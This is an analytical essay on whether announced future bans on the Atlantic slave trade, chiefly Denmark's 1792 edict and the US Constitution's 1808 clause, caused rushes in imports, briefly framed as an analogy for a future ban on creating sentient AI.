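# Surges in slave imports before announced trade bans, and whether a limit on sentient AI would cause a similar rush

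## Bans with a delayed start, and why buyers might act early

Between 1787 and 1826, several governments decided to ban the import of enslaved Africans into territories they ruled, with the bans starting months or years later. Traders and planters therefore knew roughly when legal imports would end. In some territories, traders landed more captives during the delay than before it. It is harder to establish whether the deadlines caused these increases, because sugar prices, war and newly cleared land also affected the trade. If a government announced a future ban on creating sentient AI, meaning AI systems capable of experiences that are good or bad for them, developers might similarly build such systems before the ban began. People dispute whether any such systems exist.

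### What the bans forbade

A slave trade ban outlaws importing newly enslaved people into a territory or transporting them there, but leaves slavery inside the territory legal. The British Act of March 1807, whose text appears in pdavis.nl's *Legislation on the slave trade*, made it unlawful for British subjects to buy or sell people on the African coast, ship them to the Americas, or fit out or insure a vessel for the trade. Offenders forfeited the ship and £100 for each person. The Act did not free people whom planters in Jamaica or Barbados already held, and slavery in the British colonies continued until the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833, according to EBSCO's *1807, Act on the Abolition of the Slave Trade*. Plantation owners in the Danish West Indies could also still own slaves under the Danish ban of 1792, according to the National Museum of Denmark.

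U.S. Congress' *Act Prohibiting Importation of Slaves (1807)* banned imports from 1 January 1808 but still allowed the sale of enslaved people already in the country. A captain with a ship of forty tons or more could carry them from one American port to another for sale if he listed each person's name, sex, age and stature, and swore that none had entered the country since that date. Even twenty years later, an owner could lawfully sell a woman who had landed at Charleston on 31 December 1807, but anyone who knowingly bought a woman who had landed a day after her owed a fine of $800. Lawyers now call this grandfathering, which means exempting what already exists, or is already on the market, when a rule takes effect. It matters here because a purchase made before the date kept its legal standing afterwards.

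People smuggled in after a ban took effect did not automatically go free. Congress left their fate to the state legislatures. The British Act allowed the Crown to enlist them as soldiers or sailors, or bind them as apprentices for up to fourteen years.

The notice period is the time between the announcement of a ban and the day it takes effect. It varied enormously.

| Ban or deadline | Announced | In force | Notice period |
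|---|---|---|---|
| United States Constitution | September 1787 | 1 January 1808 at the earliest | 20 years |
| Denmark-Norway, royal decree | 16 March 1792 | 1 January 1803 | nearly 11 years |
| South Carolina, trade reopened under the Constitution's date | December 1803 | 1 January 1808 | 4 years |
| United States, Act of Congress | 2 March 1807 | 1 January 1808 | 10 months |
| Britain, Act of Parliament | 25 March 1807 | 1 May 1807 for ships leaving Britain; 1 March 1808 for landing captives | 5 weeks; 11 months |
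| Spain's treaty with Britain, covering Cuba | September 1817 | May 1820 | 2 years 8 months |
| Brazil's treaty with Britain | 23 November 1826 | after 1829 | about 3 years |

These lengths are less exact than a table makes them look. The Constitution only stopped Congress from banning imports before 1808, so a buyer in 1790 had to guess whether Congress would ever ban them. British traders had far more than five weeks' warning. The House of Commons first voted for abolition in 1792, and the preamble of the 1807 Act refers to resolutions of June 1806 in which both Houses of Parliament promised to abolish the trade "with all practicable Expedition". The end date can also be imprecise. The naval history site pdavis.nl lists the Brazilian treaty as making imports illegal "after 1829", without giving a day.

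### Why legislators set the date ahead

Danish planters claimed that a sudden end to the slave trade would ruin them. According to EBSCO's *Denmark Abolishes the Slave Trade*, King Christian VII believed that an immediate ban would bankrupt many planters and put a heavier burden on the people already enslaved, so he gave planters ten years to buy more people. Einarsson's *Imperial Reform and the 1792 Abolition of the Danish Slave Trade* (2026) describes how the government then opened the trade, previously a monopoly, to all Danish nationals and offered subsidies to maximise the number of Africans transported before the ban. Because the government meant to raise imports, it is hard to judge from the Danish case what a deadline does on its own.

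Legislators also hoped that births would eventually sustain the enslaved populations. In much of the Caribbean, deaths had long exceeded births, and planters made up the difference by buying more people. The Danish edict, in the English translation that Southey reproduces in *1792*, described a future in which the islands would be cultivated by labourers "born and trained up on the same". Planters could stop buying people "after the plantations have been stocked with a sufficient number", and the authorities were to promote marriages in the meantime.

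This idea was plausible at the time. In *Ending the Slave Trade*, a chapter on the Caribbean interests behind abolition, Morgan (2010) finds that enslaved populations in some parts of the British West Indies had begun to grow naturally by the late eighteenth century. Planters there were offering relief from work around childbirth, payments for raising children and better medical care. According to a Barbadian plantation manual of 1786, enslaved populations would grow in most places if owners fed people well and worked them moderately. Just over a decade later, the planter-dominated assemblies of Grenada and St. Kitts claimed that natural growth could remove the need to import enslaved Africans.

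Abolitionists argued that ending the trade would force planters to treat enslaved people better, because planters could no longer replace those who died. But a long notice period delays that pressure. Until the supply closes, planters can work people as hard as before and buy replacements, and those who expect it to close can buy many more. *New Publication* (2024), the In the Same Sea research project's summary of an article on the Danish island of St. Croix, reports that planters there did this and that mortality rose. When the ten-year notice period ended, many plantation owners still thought it impossible to maintain the enslaved population without imports, according to the Danish National Archives' *Sources on slavery in the Danish West Indies*.

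The other reason for the delays was political bargaining. The American date came out of a compromise at the Constitutional Convention. In 1792 a large majority of British MPs voted for abolition but postponed its start by four years, and the House of Lords never ratified the measure. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, quotes a public plaque that describes Dundas, then Home Secretary, as "instrumental in deferring" abolition, though not everyone accepts that wording. In Denmark, the finance minister, Ernst Schimmelmann, led the push for the ban and was also the largest slave owner in the Danish West Indies. Morgan adds that the Danish authorities expected Britain and France to abolish the trade soon and then press smaller nations to do the same, so they gave up little by announcing a ban early and starting it late. Delay was an easy concession for all the negotiators, but it harmed Africans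 who had not yet been captured and who had no vote.

Not all slaveholders opposed a ban or wanted it delayed. Planters on the older islands, with little land left to clear, had a reason to welcome one because it would limit supply and raise the price of the people they already held. A Barbadian resident reported in 1804 that abolition would do his island no harm but would halt the expansion of newer territories such as Demerara. How common this view was is open to doubt. *Fragmentation of Atlantic Slavery and British Intercolonial Slave Trade* quotes William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, telling his constituents on the eve of abolition that most established West Indian proprietors sincerely believed it would "materially lessen their gains". The two accounts disagree about who would profit, but both are compatible with an expectation that enslaved labour would become more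 expensive, which would give buyers a reason to act early.

### How historians count arrivals

No government kept a complete register of the people traders landed. Historians work from customs returns, shipping gazettes such as *Lloyd's Lists*, newspapers, merchants' letters, crew rolls and export licences. Most of this evidence is now in SlaveVoyages, a public database of transatlantic slaving voyages. The database covers about 36,000 voyages, according to its essay on method (SlaveVoyages 2008, since updated). It probably includes more than 95 percent of voyages that left British ports, and it has some record of roughly four in five of all voyages that landed captives.

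Many voyage records lack a full count of the captives. About 18,300 of the voyages have a reported number landed alive, and only about 8,300 have a reported number embarked in Africa. Where only one figure survives, the editors estimate the other from the average death rate for that part of the African coast, which ranges from 9 percent on ships from the Windward Coast to over 19 percent on ships from South-east Africa. Where neither survives, they use the average for ships of similar type and period. Across all voyages with usable records, an average of 12.1 percent of those who embarked died on board. At that rate, a surge of 1,000 extra people landed means nearly 1,140 more people forced onto ships, of whom about 140 died at sea.

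These inferences fill gaps in the records of known voyages. A separate calculation allows for voyages that left no surviving record. In *Comments on Manning, Zhang, and Yi's "Volume and Direction"*, Eltis and Lachance (2015) explain that they estimate how complete each national fleet's records are in each period and scale up the totals accordingly. SlaveVoyages therefore offers figures for both documented voyages and estimates, so two historians can cite it for different totals for the same island and year. The estimates for the whole trade are 12.5 million people embarked and 10.7 million disembarked. A rival statistical method produced a figure of 12.2 million embarked, which suggests that the overall total is fairly reliable.

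Studying a surge requires annual figures for one small territory, and these are much less reliable. Eltis and Lachance (2010), in *Estimates of the Size and Direction of Transatlantic Slave Trade*, warn that few voyages have complete information on both route and captives, so sometimes only the intended destination is known. Some years of arrival are also inferred. Moving a handful of ships from one December to the next January, or from one island to its neighbour, can create or erase a peak in the figures.

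A ban can also bias the records, because captains have a reason to lie once part of the trade is illegal. From 1815, after Portugal had agreed by treaty to keep its slave traders south of the equator, ships arriving at Bahia in Brazil usually reported that they came from ports just north of the Congo, but British officials were convinced that they still traded further north. Records are generally more honest before a deadline than after it, so part of a sharp fall in recorded imports at the deadline may be due to false reporting.

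### Telling a deadline effect from an ordinary boom

A surge is a rise in imports during the notice period above the level of the years before it, whatever its cause. Excess imports are the part of a surge that would not have happened without the coming ban. Shipping records can show a surge, but excess imports are always an estimate because they depend on what traders would have done without the ban. That estimate matters here because the bans of 1792 to 1807 fell in the busiest decades of the trade. According to Morgan, an average of eighty thousand Africans a year crossed the Atlantic between 1780 and 1810, just over half of them in British, American or Danish ships. Imports into almost any growing colony might have risen in those years even without a ban.

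The simplest way to check whether a deadline caused a surge in imports is to look at when the surge came within the notice period. Purchases driven by a deadline should increase as the date approaches, while a boom with another cause begins when that cause does, for example when a peace treaty reopens the sea lanes or a rival producer collapses. If imports jump in the second year of ten and then level off, the deadline is a weak explanation. The collapse in imports after the date is not evidence of a rush, because the ban causes it either way. Timing can mislead when two causes start at about the same time. The great slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, the leading sugar colony, broke out in August 1791, seven months before the Danish decree.

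Comparison with a market that faced no deadline can help separate the deadline's effect from shared causes such as demand for sugar. Cuban planters in the 1790s sold sugar into the same world market as planters on St. Croix but faced no closing date. If slave imports rose equally fast in both places, common demand would explain most of the rise. If they rose much faster on St. Croix, the deadline would be a plausible cause. However, the same ships could serve both markets. A captain who hurried to land captives on St. Croix before the ban did not land them in Cuba, so the deadline could reduce Cuban imports while increasing those to St. Croix. The gap between the two would then overstate the number of additional people taken from Africa.

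The remaining check is to compare prices before and after the ban began, though this evidence is the hardest to interpret. Buyers who hurry must expect captives to cost more later. If the price rose well above its old level once the ban began, early buyers had judged correctly and the motive is plausible. If it hardly moved, they either misjudged or bought for some other reason, such as a good sugar price that year. Buyers who foresee a shortage also bid up prices during the notice period, which leaves a smaller jump when the ban starts. A large, sudden jump therefore suggests that few people had planned for the ban, or that they could not get enough ships and credit to act on their plans. Sale records mix men, women and children, and cash sales with sales on long credit, so a change in whom traders sold can look like a change in price.

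### The buyer's arithmetic

Buying ahead means buying something earlier than one otherwise would because it will soon be banned or scarce. The cost of doing so explains much of when a rush should come. The calculation below describes how buyers reasoned, so it includes a death only as a loss to the owner. It does not measure what any person was worth.

Take a planter who will want one more worker on the day a ban begins, k years from now. He can wait and pay the price of that day, or buy now at today's price, P. Money spent now could have earned interest at a yearly rate r (or he must borrow it at that rate), so by the date each purchase has cost him P(1+r)^k. Some of the people he buys will die in the meantime. If a share d dies each year, a share (1−d)^k is still alive at the date, and to have one living worker then he must buy 1/(1−d)^k people now, on average. Suppose finally that the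 work they do while he waits just covers their upkeep. Buying early then pays only if the price he expects after the ban is higher than

P(1+r)^k / (1−d)^k

In an invented example, the price P is 100, the interest rate is 8 percent and the yearly death rate is 5 percent. Buying two years early saves money only if the later price exceeds 100 × 1.166 / 0.903, or about 129. Buying five years early saves money only if the later price exceeds about 190. The table compares these figures with the same calculation at 3 percent interest.

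| Years bought ahead | Later price needed, interest at 8% | Later price needed, interest at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 108 |
| 2 | 129 | 118 |
| 5 | 190 | 150 |
| 10 | 361 | 224 |

The second term of the sum represents people's deaths. At 5 percent a year, about 23 of every hundred people bought five years before a ban would die before it took effect.

The assumption about upkeep is somewhat doubtful. Planters bought people because their labour usually earned more than it cost to feed and house them, and any such surplus lowers the later price needed to make buying early worthwhile. But where the surplus was large, the planter would have bought that year even without a ban, so the purchase should not count as an excess import. The formula fits the marginal case, in which the planter would otherwise have bought the person later.

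The buyer's decision also depends on how many births he expects. If he had read the Barbadian manual, he might expect births to offset deaths entirely, since the law made the children his property too. Setting d to zero lowers the price needed to justify buying five years ahead from 190 to 147. But he should then also expect less scarcity after the ban, because his neighbours would need to buy fewer people, so the net effect on early buying could go either way.

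Buying should bunch near the date the ban takes effect, because someone who buys three months early needs the later price to be only about 3 percent higher, while someone who buys ten years early needs it to more than triple. A ban announced ten years ahead should therefore add little to imports in the first years after the announcement, unless something else is raising them, and doubling the notice should not come close to doubling the rush. Shipping would have limited the bunching somewhat, because traders needed vessels, crews and many months for a voyage, and the cost of each captive would climb if everyone waited for the final season. Parliament seems to have foreseen the danger of a rush. pdavis.nl's *Acts of Parliament on slavery and the slave trade* lists a July 1806 law that barred most ships new to the African trade from entering it for two years.

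Cheap credit should lead planters to buy earlier. If a planter expects a price of 150 after the ban, it is worth buying about three years ahead when borrowing at 8 percent, and about five years ahead at 3 percent. A government that lends to planters during the notice period, as the Danish state did, therefore makes the rush longer as well as larger.

Expected smuggling weakens the motive to buy early, because an illegal supply limits the later price to the smuggler's costs plus a premium for the risk of seizure and fines. Doubt about whether the ban will start on time also weakens it. If our planter sees an even chance that the price goes to 150 or that the government backs down and it stays at 100, he expects 125, and at 8 percent interest he should buy less than two years ahead instead of three. But a planter who suspects that the trade may close sooner than announced has reason to buy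 at once. After the Commons vote of 1792, British planters could never rule out that the next session of Parliament would end the trade.

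## Denmark-Norway's ten years of notice, 1792 to 1802

Denmark-Norway ruled three small Caribbean islands, St. Thomas, St. John and St. Croix, now the US Virgin Islands. It also held forts on the Gold Coast, in present-day Ghana, where its traders bought captives. St. Croix was the flattest island and the best suited to sugar. Planters there had to send their sugar to Denmark, where refiners processed it and merchants sold much of it abroad, so Copenhagen had a large interest in the plantations but a much smaller one in the slave trade. Most Danish ships in the West India trade sailed directly between Copenhagen and the Caribbean, and voyages by way of Africa dwindled to a very small share of the traffic, according to Gøbel's *Den danske besejling af Vestindien og Guinea 1671-1838*.

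### The commission of 1791

Few Danes questioned the slave trade before the 1780s. In 1760 the bishop of Copenhagen, Erik Pontoppidan, argued that Africans were already so poor that slavery made them no worse off, and that it gave them the chance to become Christians. *Danmarks slavehandelsforbud 1792* (Gøbel 2009) identifies the physician Paul Erdmann Isert as the most important Danish critic. Isert had sailed from the Gold Coast to St. Croix on the *Christiansborg* with 452 captives, who rebelled, seized much of the ship and threatened to blow it up. By the time the crew regained control, 34 of the captives were dead. The captain reported that the crew had always treated the captives with tender care, and that the hope of freedom had driven them to rebel. In 1788 Isert published a book on the horrors of the trade. He proposed plantations in Africa, where enslaved people could grow sugar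 without crossing the ocean.

Ernst Schimmelmann, the finance minister, turned these doubts into policy, although by far the largest part of his income came from his family's four plantations in the islands. The plantations held more than a thousand enslaved people and produced 350 tons of sugar and 175,000 litres of rum a year. The family also owned a sugar refinery in Copenhagen, a gun factory and about a dozen ships.

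The British Parliament rejected abolition on 18 April 1791, but Schimmelmann expected the proposal to return and eventually pass. He sounded out A. P. Bernstorff, who led the government, and the head of the customs office that administered the islands, and by June they had an informal agreement. On 16 July he dictated a twenty-page memorandum for a commission that the king did not appoint until 5 August. Its members were Schimmelmann and six senior officials, and Schimmelmann's private secretary ran its paperwork. The commission's official task was only to organise the trade better. On 28 December its members signed a 102-page report, which took most of its ideas from the memorandum.

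The commissioners concluded that the slave trade contributed very little to Danish commerce and shipping. They also calculated that about 16 percent of the captives on Danish ships usually died during the crossing in the 1780s, compared with an average of 12.1 percent in the SlaveVoyages records. Green-Pedersen later used their archive as the main source for *Om forholdene på danske slaveskibe*, a study of conditions and deaths on board.

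### Why the plan required more captives

The commissioners' main problem was that the islands' enslaved population could not sustain itself. Olsen's *Godserne på St. Croix 1733-1800* quotes the historian Jens Vibæk, who called the islands crematoria and reckoned that St. Croix alone used up 575 newly imported people a year. One reason was that traders shipped far more men than women. According to Gøbel, 56 percent of the captives on Danish ships in this period were men and 10 percent were boys, so about a third were women and girls.

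A population with few women can shrink even where treatment is no worse than elsewhere. Suppose that 50 of every thousand people on an island die each year. If a third of the people are female, every hundred women and girls must bear 15 children a year to replace the dead. If half are female, ten children are enough. Buying more women would therefore help to close the gap between births and deaths.

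The commissioners therefore recommended ten years of free imports before the ban, to enlarge the enslaved population and change its balance of sexes and ages. The state would lend planters money for this and try to persuade them that enslaved people who lived in better conditions would have more children, which would save planters the cost of buying replacements. The delay was meant only to allow this buildup, so ministers would have seen a rise in imports during the 1790s as a sign that the policy was working.

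The plan left little time for births to replace imports. A child born on St. Croix in 1793 was nine when imports stopped, so births during the notice period could supply few adult workers by 1803. Planters who needed adults by then had to buy them.

### What the edict ordered

King Christian VII signed the edict on 16 March 1792. It barred Danish subjects from trading in slaves after 1 January 1803, except within the islands. Until then, ships of every nation could bring captives to the islands. For each captive landed, the government allowed the export of a certain quantity of sugar, and it preferred women. Colonial sugar otherwise had to go to Danish refiners, so this was presumably a valuable licence to sell it elsewhere.

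The government also gave tax relief for importing women, according to the National Museum of Denmark's *The Danish Colony in the West Indies*. There was talk of plantations on which enslaved women would raise the next generation of slaves. The government was treating women as a means of producing workers, and the tax relief gave traders a reason to seek out more of them in Africa.

The edict also banned the export of enslaved people from the colony, presumably to keep new arrivals there. The historian Bendtsen mentions an earlier Danish export ban, which was meant to stop British planters from moving with their workers to islands that France had ceded in 1763 but still permitted transit trading. Transit trading matters for the import figures because captives who passed through a Danish harbour on the way to another colony never joined the islands' population.

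### The state's loans

Many planters could not have bought extra slaves before the ban with their own money. They had borrowed heavily from Dutch merchant houses, which charged lower interest but insisted on selling the planters' sugar themselves. In 1785 and 1786 the Danish crown bought the claims of one such house, ter Borch & Zonen, which had failed, and replaced the Dutch debt with state loans. According to Olsen, this reduced the planters' debts by about a third. The state was therefore already a major creditor of the plantations when it issued the edict.

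Planters who owed the state money had to send it regular reports. The Danish National Archives hold these planters' weekly returns on their enslaved workers, monthly lists of the people they had punished and how, and monthly hospital reports naming the sick and their illnesses. Few of these series are complete, but officials in the 1790s had at least some way to see how indebted planters treated the people they enslaved.

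In 1792 the government added a loan for buying captives, which became known as the "Negro loan". On 30 August 1793 it established a commission to give financial help to planters on St. Croix. Planters wrote to this commission throughout the notice period (*Register of letters and applications received*, 1793 to 1803). Officials also assessed how many captives the planters needed (*Files concerning valuations of the need for Negroes*, 1792 to 1803). The commission corresponded with the directorate in Copenhagen that managed the planters' older debts (*Copybook concerning correspondence with colleges and the Debt Liquidation Directorate in Copenhagen*). The Danish National Archives holds all three sets of records.

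The government offered a further loan on 11 June 1800, two and a half years before the deadline. The applications survive in the Danish National Archives' *Incoming applications concerning the Negro loan of June 11, 1800*. So the state was still financing purchases late in the notice period, when a planter who feared the ban would have been most eager to buy even without a loan.

Smaller estates relied on state credit more than large ones, which could borrow elsewhere. In 1792, 141 of St. Croix's 197 plantations held fewer than a hundred enslaved people, and only six held more than two hundred. Without the state loans, many smaller owners probably could not have bought more enslaved people before the deadline.

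### Attempts to extend the period

Planters used the loans but did not expect the government to enforce the ban. According to Gøbel, they asked several times for a delay, and the government refused each time. The ban took effect on 1 January 1803, as announced.

The planters kept complaining, and in 1804 the government surveyed every plantation on the three islands to decide whether to extend the transitional period. Officials recorded each enslaved person's sex, age, marital status, birthplace, occupation and religion, along with the number of houses and the land available for growing food. The government then decided against an extension.

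The government enforced the ban much less firmly at sea and in Africa. A few Danish ships continued to trade illegally, and some Danish sailors joined foreign slavers. On the Gold Coast, where the trade had been almost the only reason for the Danish presence, it continued nearly unhindered into the 1820s, and local Danish officials took part. The government does seem to have wanted another purpose for the settlement, as Hopkins (2009) describes how it began exploring new uses for it after 1792.

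Foreign ships could also still legally use St. Thomas as a free port on their way to other colonies. Danish officials counted about 2,000 captives a year passing through between 1803 and 1807. British forces occupied the islands in December 1807, which ended all imports and exports of enslaved people.

Planters who doubted that the ban would take effect had less reason to buy ahead of it. If most planters on St. Croix expected the government to give way, they must have bought more people for another reason, such as cheap credit or good sugar prices. But their repeated appeals suggest that they were at least worried, and worried planters might well have bought early while also petitioning.

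### Why Copenhagen acted

Historians disagree about why the government ended a trade that it first paid to enlarge. Gøbel thinks Schimmelmann expected British pressure and knew that the Danish trade struggled to make a profit, partly because the African forts were expensive, but was also a convinced humanitarian. Morgan puts more weight on strategy, describing the edict as a pre-emptive move by ministers who wanted to avoid a clash at sea with the major powers. The National Museum of Denmark says the decision was ultimately about economics, because every death on the crossing cost the traders money.

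The documents give some support to each view. The edict contains no moral argument against the trade. The commissioners ended their report by telling the king that a ban would impress other slave-trading nations, might be a blessing to whole peoples and would bring him great honour. They may have believed this, or they may have thought it would persuade him.

Einarsson argues that the humanitarian and strategic explanations are too narrow. In the years before the edict, Danish authorities dismantled trade monopolies in Iceland and Finnmark (in northern Norway), debated ending another in Greenland, and extensively reformed farming at home. In his view, officials had come to favour free trade and free labour, and the ban was part of that change. His argument explains well why the government opened the slave trade to all Danish subjects in 1792. It is less convincing on free labour, since the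 government left slavery in place and lent planters money to extend it. Danes of the period compared enslaved workers with the peasants who owed labour to Danish landlords, but Olsen doubts that the comparison is very meaningful.

Whichever motive mattered most, ministers wanted the plantations to survive the ban and believed this required importing more captives before it began. The disagreement over motive therefore matters more for judging how much credit Denmark deserves for abolition than for explaining the surge.

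### How many people arrived

By Gøbel's count, Danish ships made about 350 voyages from Africa to the Caribbean between the 1660s and 1802 and carried about 100,000 people. The trade peaked during the notice period. From 1793 to 1802, an average of 13 ships carried 2,500 captives a year, or about 25,000 over the decade, a quarter of the total. The average before 1793 was under 600 captives a year, but comparing the two averages exaggerates the increase because the earlier one includes decades before Denmark bought St. Croix in 1733.

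Other sources give higher totals. The National Museum puts the whole Danish trade at around 120,000 people. Black Women in Europe's *the danish norwegian slave ship fredensborg*, which repeats material from a UNESCO project, gives some 30,000 for the last decade of legal trade. Deaths at sea could explain both differences. If 16 percent of captives died on the way, about 100,800 of the 120,000 would have landed, and about 25,200 of the 30,000. This is only a guess, and it is weakened by Gøbel's description of his 2,500 a year as people on board.

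The number of people per ship is also puzzling. Thirteen ships carrying 2,500 people averages about 190 per ship, but Gøbel gives an average of 349 for the period around the 1780s. Smaller vessels may have entered the trade once the government opened it. At the earlier average, thirteen ships would have carried about 4,500 people a year.

These figures are a poor guide to how many people planters on the Danish islands bought. Danish captains sold many of their captives on foreign islands, especially French ones, while foreign ships brought others to the Danish colony. Net imports, meaning arrivals minus people shipped on, are a better measure. Olsen reports Green-Pedersen's estimate that net imports to the three islands were about 53,000 between 1733 and 1803. Only about 36,000 enslaved people were living there in 1803, including those born there, which gives some idea of how many had died.

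Population counts provide another way to estimate the surge. The whole colony's enslaved population rose from 28,000 in 1791 to 36,000 in 1803, according to Gøbel, even though deaths still exceeded births. Olsen gives a longer series for St. Croix, and the last column below is calculated from his counts.

| Year | Enslaved people on St. Croix | Average yearly change since previous count |
|---|---|---|
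| 1742 | 1,749 | – |
| 1754 | 7,705 | +496 |
| 1766 | 17,197 | +791 |
| 1780 | 22,639 | +389 |
| 1792 | 21,840 | −67 |
| 1804 | 27,351 | +459 |

The National Park Service's *Saint Croix's Golden Age of Sugar* gives 26,500 for 1803, which is close to Olsen's figure for the following year.

The population fell slightly in the twelve years before the edict and rose by a quarter in the twelve years after it. If deaths exceeded births by the same number in both periods, net imports must have been about 6,300 higher in the second, or roughly 525 more people a year. Using Vibæk's figure of 575 a year for the excess of deaths, net imports to St. Croix would have roughly doubled, from about 500 a year before 1792 to just over 1,000 a year afterwards.

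This rough estimate of the surge is probably too low. If the death rate rose after 1792, planters had to buy more people to reach the same population in 1804. At the commission's rate of deaths at sea, landing 6,300 additional people meant forcing about 7,500 onto ships, of whom about 1,200 died before arrival. Some of these people might have been taken to other colonies if planters on St. Croix had not bought them.

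These figures cannot show when in the notice period imports rose, because Gøbel's averages cover ten years and Olsen's counts are twelve years apart. Imports could have jumped in 1793, climbed steadily or peaked in 1802.

### Work and deaths on St. Croix

The most direct research on what happened to the people who arrived is a 2024 article by Rasmus Christensen, Justin Roberts and Philip Morgan, "The Paradox of Abolition", which In the Same Sea summarises. The historians found that planters on St. Croix between 1792 and 1804 imported more captives and also made people work harder. Some planters switched to Otaheite cane, which took more labour but could grow on poorer soil, so they extended their fields onto land they had not previously used for sugar. Mortality rose in both the short and long term.

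The island's geography makes this account plausible. According to Olsen, only about 100 of St. Croix's 213 square kilometres were suitable for growing sugar, so any large expansion meant using worse land. The soil was also wearing out. In 1738 planters expected to replant a field every twelve to fourteen years. By the 1760s they expected seven to ten harvests from one planting, and by the 1790s only four to six. Each replanting meant more work for the people in the fields, whatever variety the planter chose. During the harvest, more than a hundred windmills and almost as many animal-powered mills ran day and night.

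It is harder to establish that the coming ban caused the additional deaths. The arrival of many people weakened by about three months at sea could have raised the death rate even if working conditions stayed the same. High sugar prices could also have led planters to drive people harder without any ban. But the deadline did make it easier for planters to ignore the commission's hopes. For ten years they could get state loans to buy replacements, and Gøbel concludes that importing people apparently paid better than improving conditions for those already there.

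Enslaved people gained some legal protection after imports ended. Danish courts in the eighteenth century rarely punished owners for abusing them, and Olsen finds that courts began to do so more consistently only after the ban took effect in 1803. This fits what abolitionists predicted. But the long-term rise in mortality suggests that any benefit was small compared with the harm planters did while building up their enslaved workforce before the ban.

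### Why prices did not jump

If the ban had made labour suddenly scarce, the price of enslaved people should have risen after 1802. Bendtsen tested this with the 1764 to 1848 auction books of Christiansted, the main town on St. Croix. He included only adults sold individually and in the local currency, which left 5,391 sales. He found that the end of the transatlantic trade did not raise prices in the short term. In the longer term it contributed to a decline in the island's internal slave market.

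The sample averages only about 63 sales a year, so a modest price change over two or three years could be hard to detect. But by the arithmetic set out earlier, someone who borrowed at 8 percent to buy three years ahead needed the later price to be about 47 percent higher to break even. Even at 3 percent, he needed a rise of about 27 percent. Planters who bought early purely to avoid higher prices therefore probably lost money.

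Prices may have stayed flat because so many planters bought ahead. If most estates already had the workers they wanted on 1 January 1803, few owners needed to bid for more, and the shortage would appear only as those workers died or grew old. The captives passing through St. Thomas may also have supplied a local black market, and planters who hoped that legal imports would resume had little reason to pay much extra in 1803.

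Alternatively, planters may have done little buying ahead. Those who had bought people to grow more sugar immediately did not need the price to rise later. Bendtsen's evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it counts against the idea that planters correctly foresaw a sudden shortage and profited from it. He found that some slaveholders made money from speculation, but found no evidence of large professional dealers.

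### The sugar boom

The revolt in Saint-Domingue began in August 1791, the month the king appointed Schimmelmann's commission. The colony's sugar production collapsed, and the price of sugar in Paris at least doubled. Planters elsewhere could now earn more from each additional worker, so they had a reason to buy people whether or not their own government planned a ban.

St. Croix was well placed to benefit because Denmark-Norway stayed neutral in most of the wars between the larger colonial powers, so its merchants could keep trading while their rivals' ships were at risk. The National Park Service notes that the island's good years coincided with such wars, and Britain and France went to war again in 1793. The Park Service also describes the world sugar price in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries as stable. That seems to contradict a boom, although a price that is stable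 over decades can still rise sharply for a few years.

Planters' use of land also suggests that sugar prices mattered. They shifted to growing Otaheite cane on marginal land, which high sugar prices would have made worth planting. Fear of the coming ban alone would have given them a reason to buy enslaved workers, but no particular reason to plant poor soil straight away. A boom therefore explains the shift more easily, although planters who had bought additional workers ahead of the ban would also have looked for somewhere to use them.

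St. Croix's enslaved population had grown faster in an earlier period, without any deadline. It increased by about 790 people a year between 1754 and 1766, compared with about 460 a year between 1792 and 1804. Settlers were still clearing the island in the earlier period, so the two are not closely comparable. But the earlier growth shows that rising demand for sugar and easier credit could produce an increase at least as large as the one after the edict.

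However, the boom cannot explain the government's plan, because Schimmelmann wrote his memorandum on 16 July, before the revolt began, and the commission adopted most of its ideas. The boom also cannot explain why the state paid for purchases and rewarded the import of women. Those measures came from the decision to end the trade, so the ban caused at least some of the increase, even if planters bought people because credit was cheap rather than because the ban was approaching.

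The deadline, the loans and the sugar boom probably all increased slave imports, and the effect of the loans is the hardest to separate from that of the deadline. Even if yearly records showed that imports peaked in 1801 and 1802, this would not prove planters were rushing to beat the ban, because the loan of June 1800 could have produced the same peak.

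## The United States Constitution's deferral to 1808

The United States Constitution gave slave traders almost twice as much time as the Danish edict, but it did not announce a ban. Until 1808, Article I, Section 9 stopped Congress from prohibiting "the migration or importation of such persons" as the existing states chose to admit. Congress could tax these imports at up to ten dollars a person. Article V ruled out any amendment to this clause before 1808, so opponents of the trade could not bring the date forward.

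The clause restrained only Congress. Each state could close its own ports at any time, and Congress could keep captives out of any new state. It did not require Congress to ban the trade in 1808 or later. For planters, the clause worked more as a guarantee of twenty years without federal interference than as a warning of a ban.

### The bargain of August 1787

Historians know the negotiation mainly from the notes of James Madison, a Virginia delegate, which appear in Teaching American History's *Constitutional Convention*. The August draft would have barred Congress from ever prohibiting or taxing slave imports. On 21 August Luther Martin of Maryland moved to let Congress do either. He pointed out that the delegates planned to count five enslaved people as three free ones when allotting House seats, so a state could gain power in Congress by importing captives. John Rutledge of South Carolina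 answered that religion and humanity had nothing to do with the matter, and that the real question was whether the southern states would join the Union.

Charles Pinckney, also of South Carolina, said that his state would reject any constitution that banned the trade, but might end imports itself if the other states left it alone. Abraham Baldwin thought the same might happen in Georgia. James Wilson of Pennsylvania doubted this, because states that meant to stop importing slaves soon would be unlikely to refuse to join a union that might ban imports. General Charles Cotesworth Pinckney, another South Carolinian, then admitted that his state would only stop its imports "occasionally, as she now does". South Carolina had closed its ports to slave imports five months earlier, so its delegates were defending a right that the state was not using.

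Opponents of the trade also had economic interests. George Mason of Virginia called it an "infernal traffic" and warned that settlers would fill the western lands with slaves brought through South Carolina and Georgia. General Pinckney replied that Virginia would profit from a ban, because it had more slaves than it wanted and their value would rise. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut said that planters in Virginia and Maryland could raise enslaved children more cheaply than they could import people, while those in the "sickly rice swamps" further south relied on imports. Planters on the older British islands had the same reason to welcome a ban.

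Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania suggested that the northern and southern states strike a bargain covering slave imports, export taxes and shipping laws. The delegates voted seven states to three to send the clause to a committee, which proposed letting Congress ban slave imports starting in 1800.

On 25 August General Pinckney moved to change 1800 to 1808, and Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts seconded him. Only Madison spoke against the change, according to the full record of that day in Teaching American History's *CC Day 70*. He warned that twenty years would "produce all the mischief that can be apprehended from the liberty to import slaves". He thought so long a term would dishonour the country more than leaving the subject out of the Constitution. The motion passed seven states to four, and would have failed without New Hampshire, Massachusetts and Connecticut, which voted with Maryland,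 Georgia and the Carolinas. Madison recorded no argument for choosing 1808.

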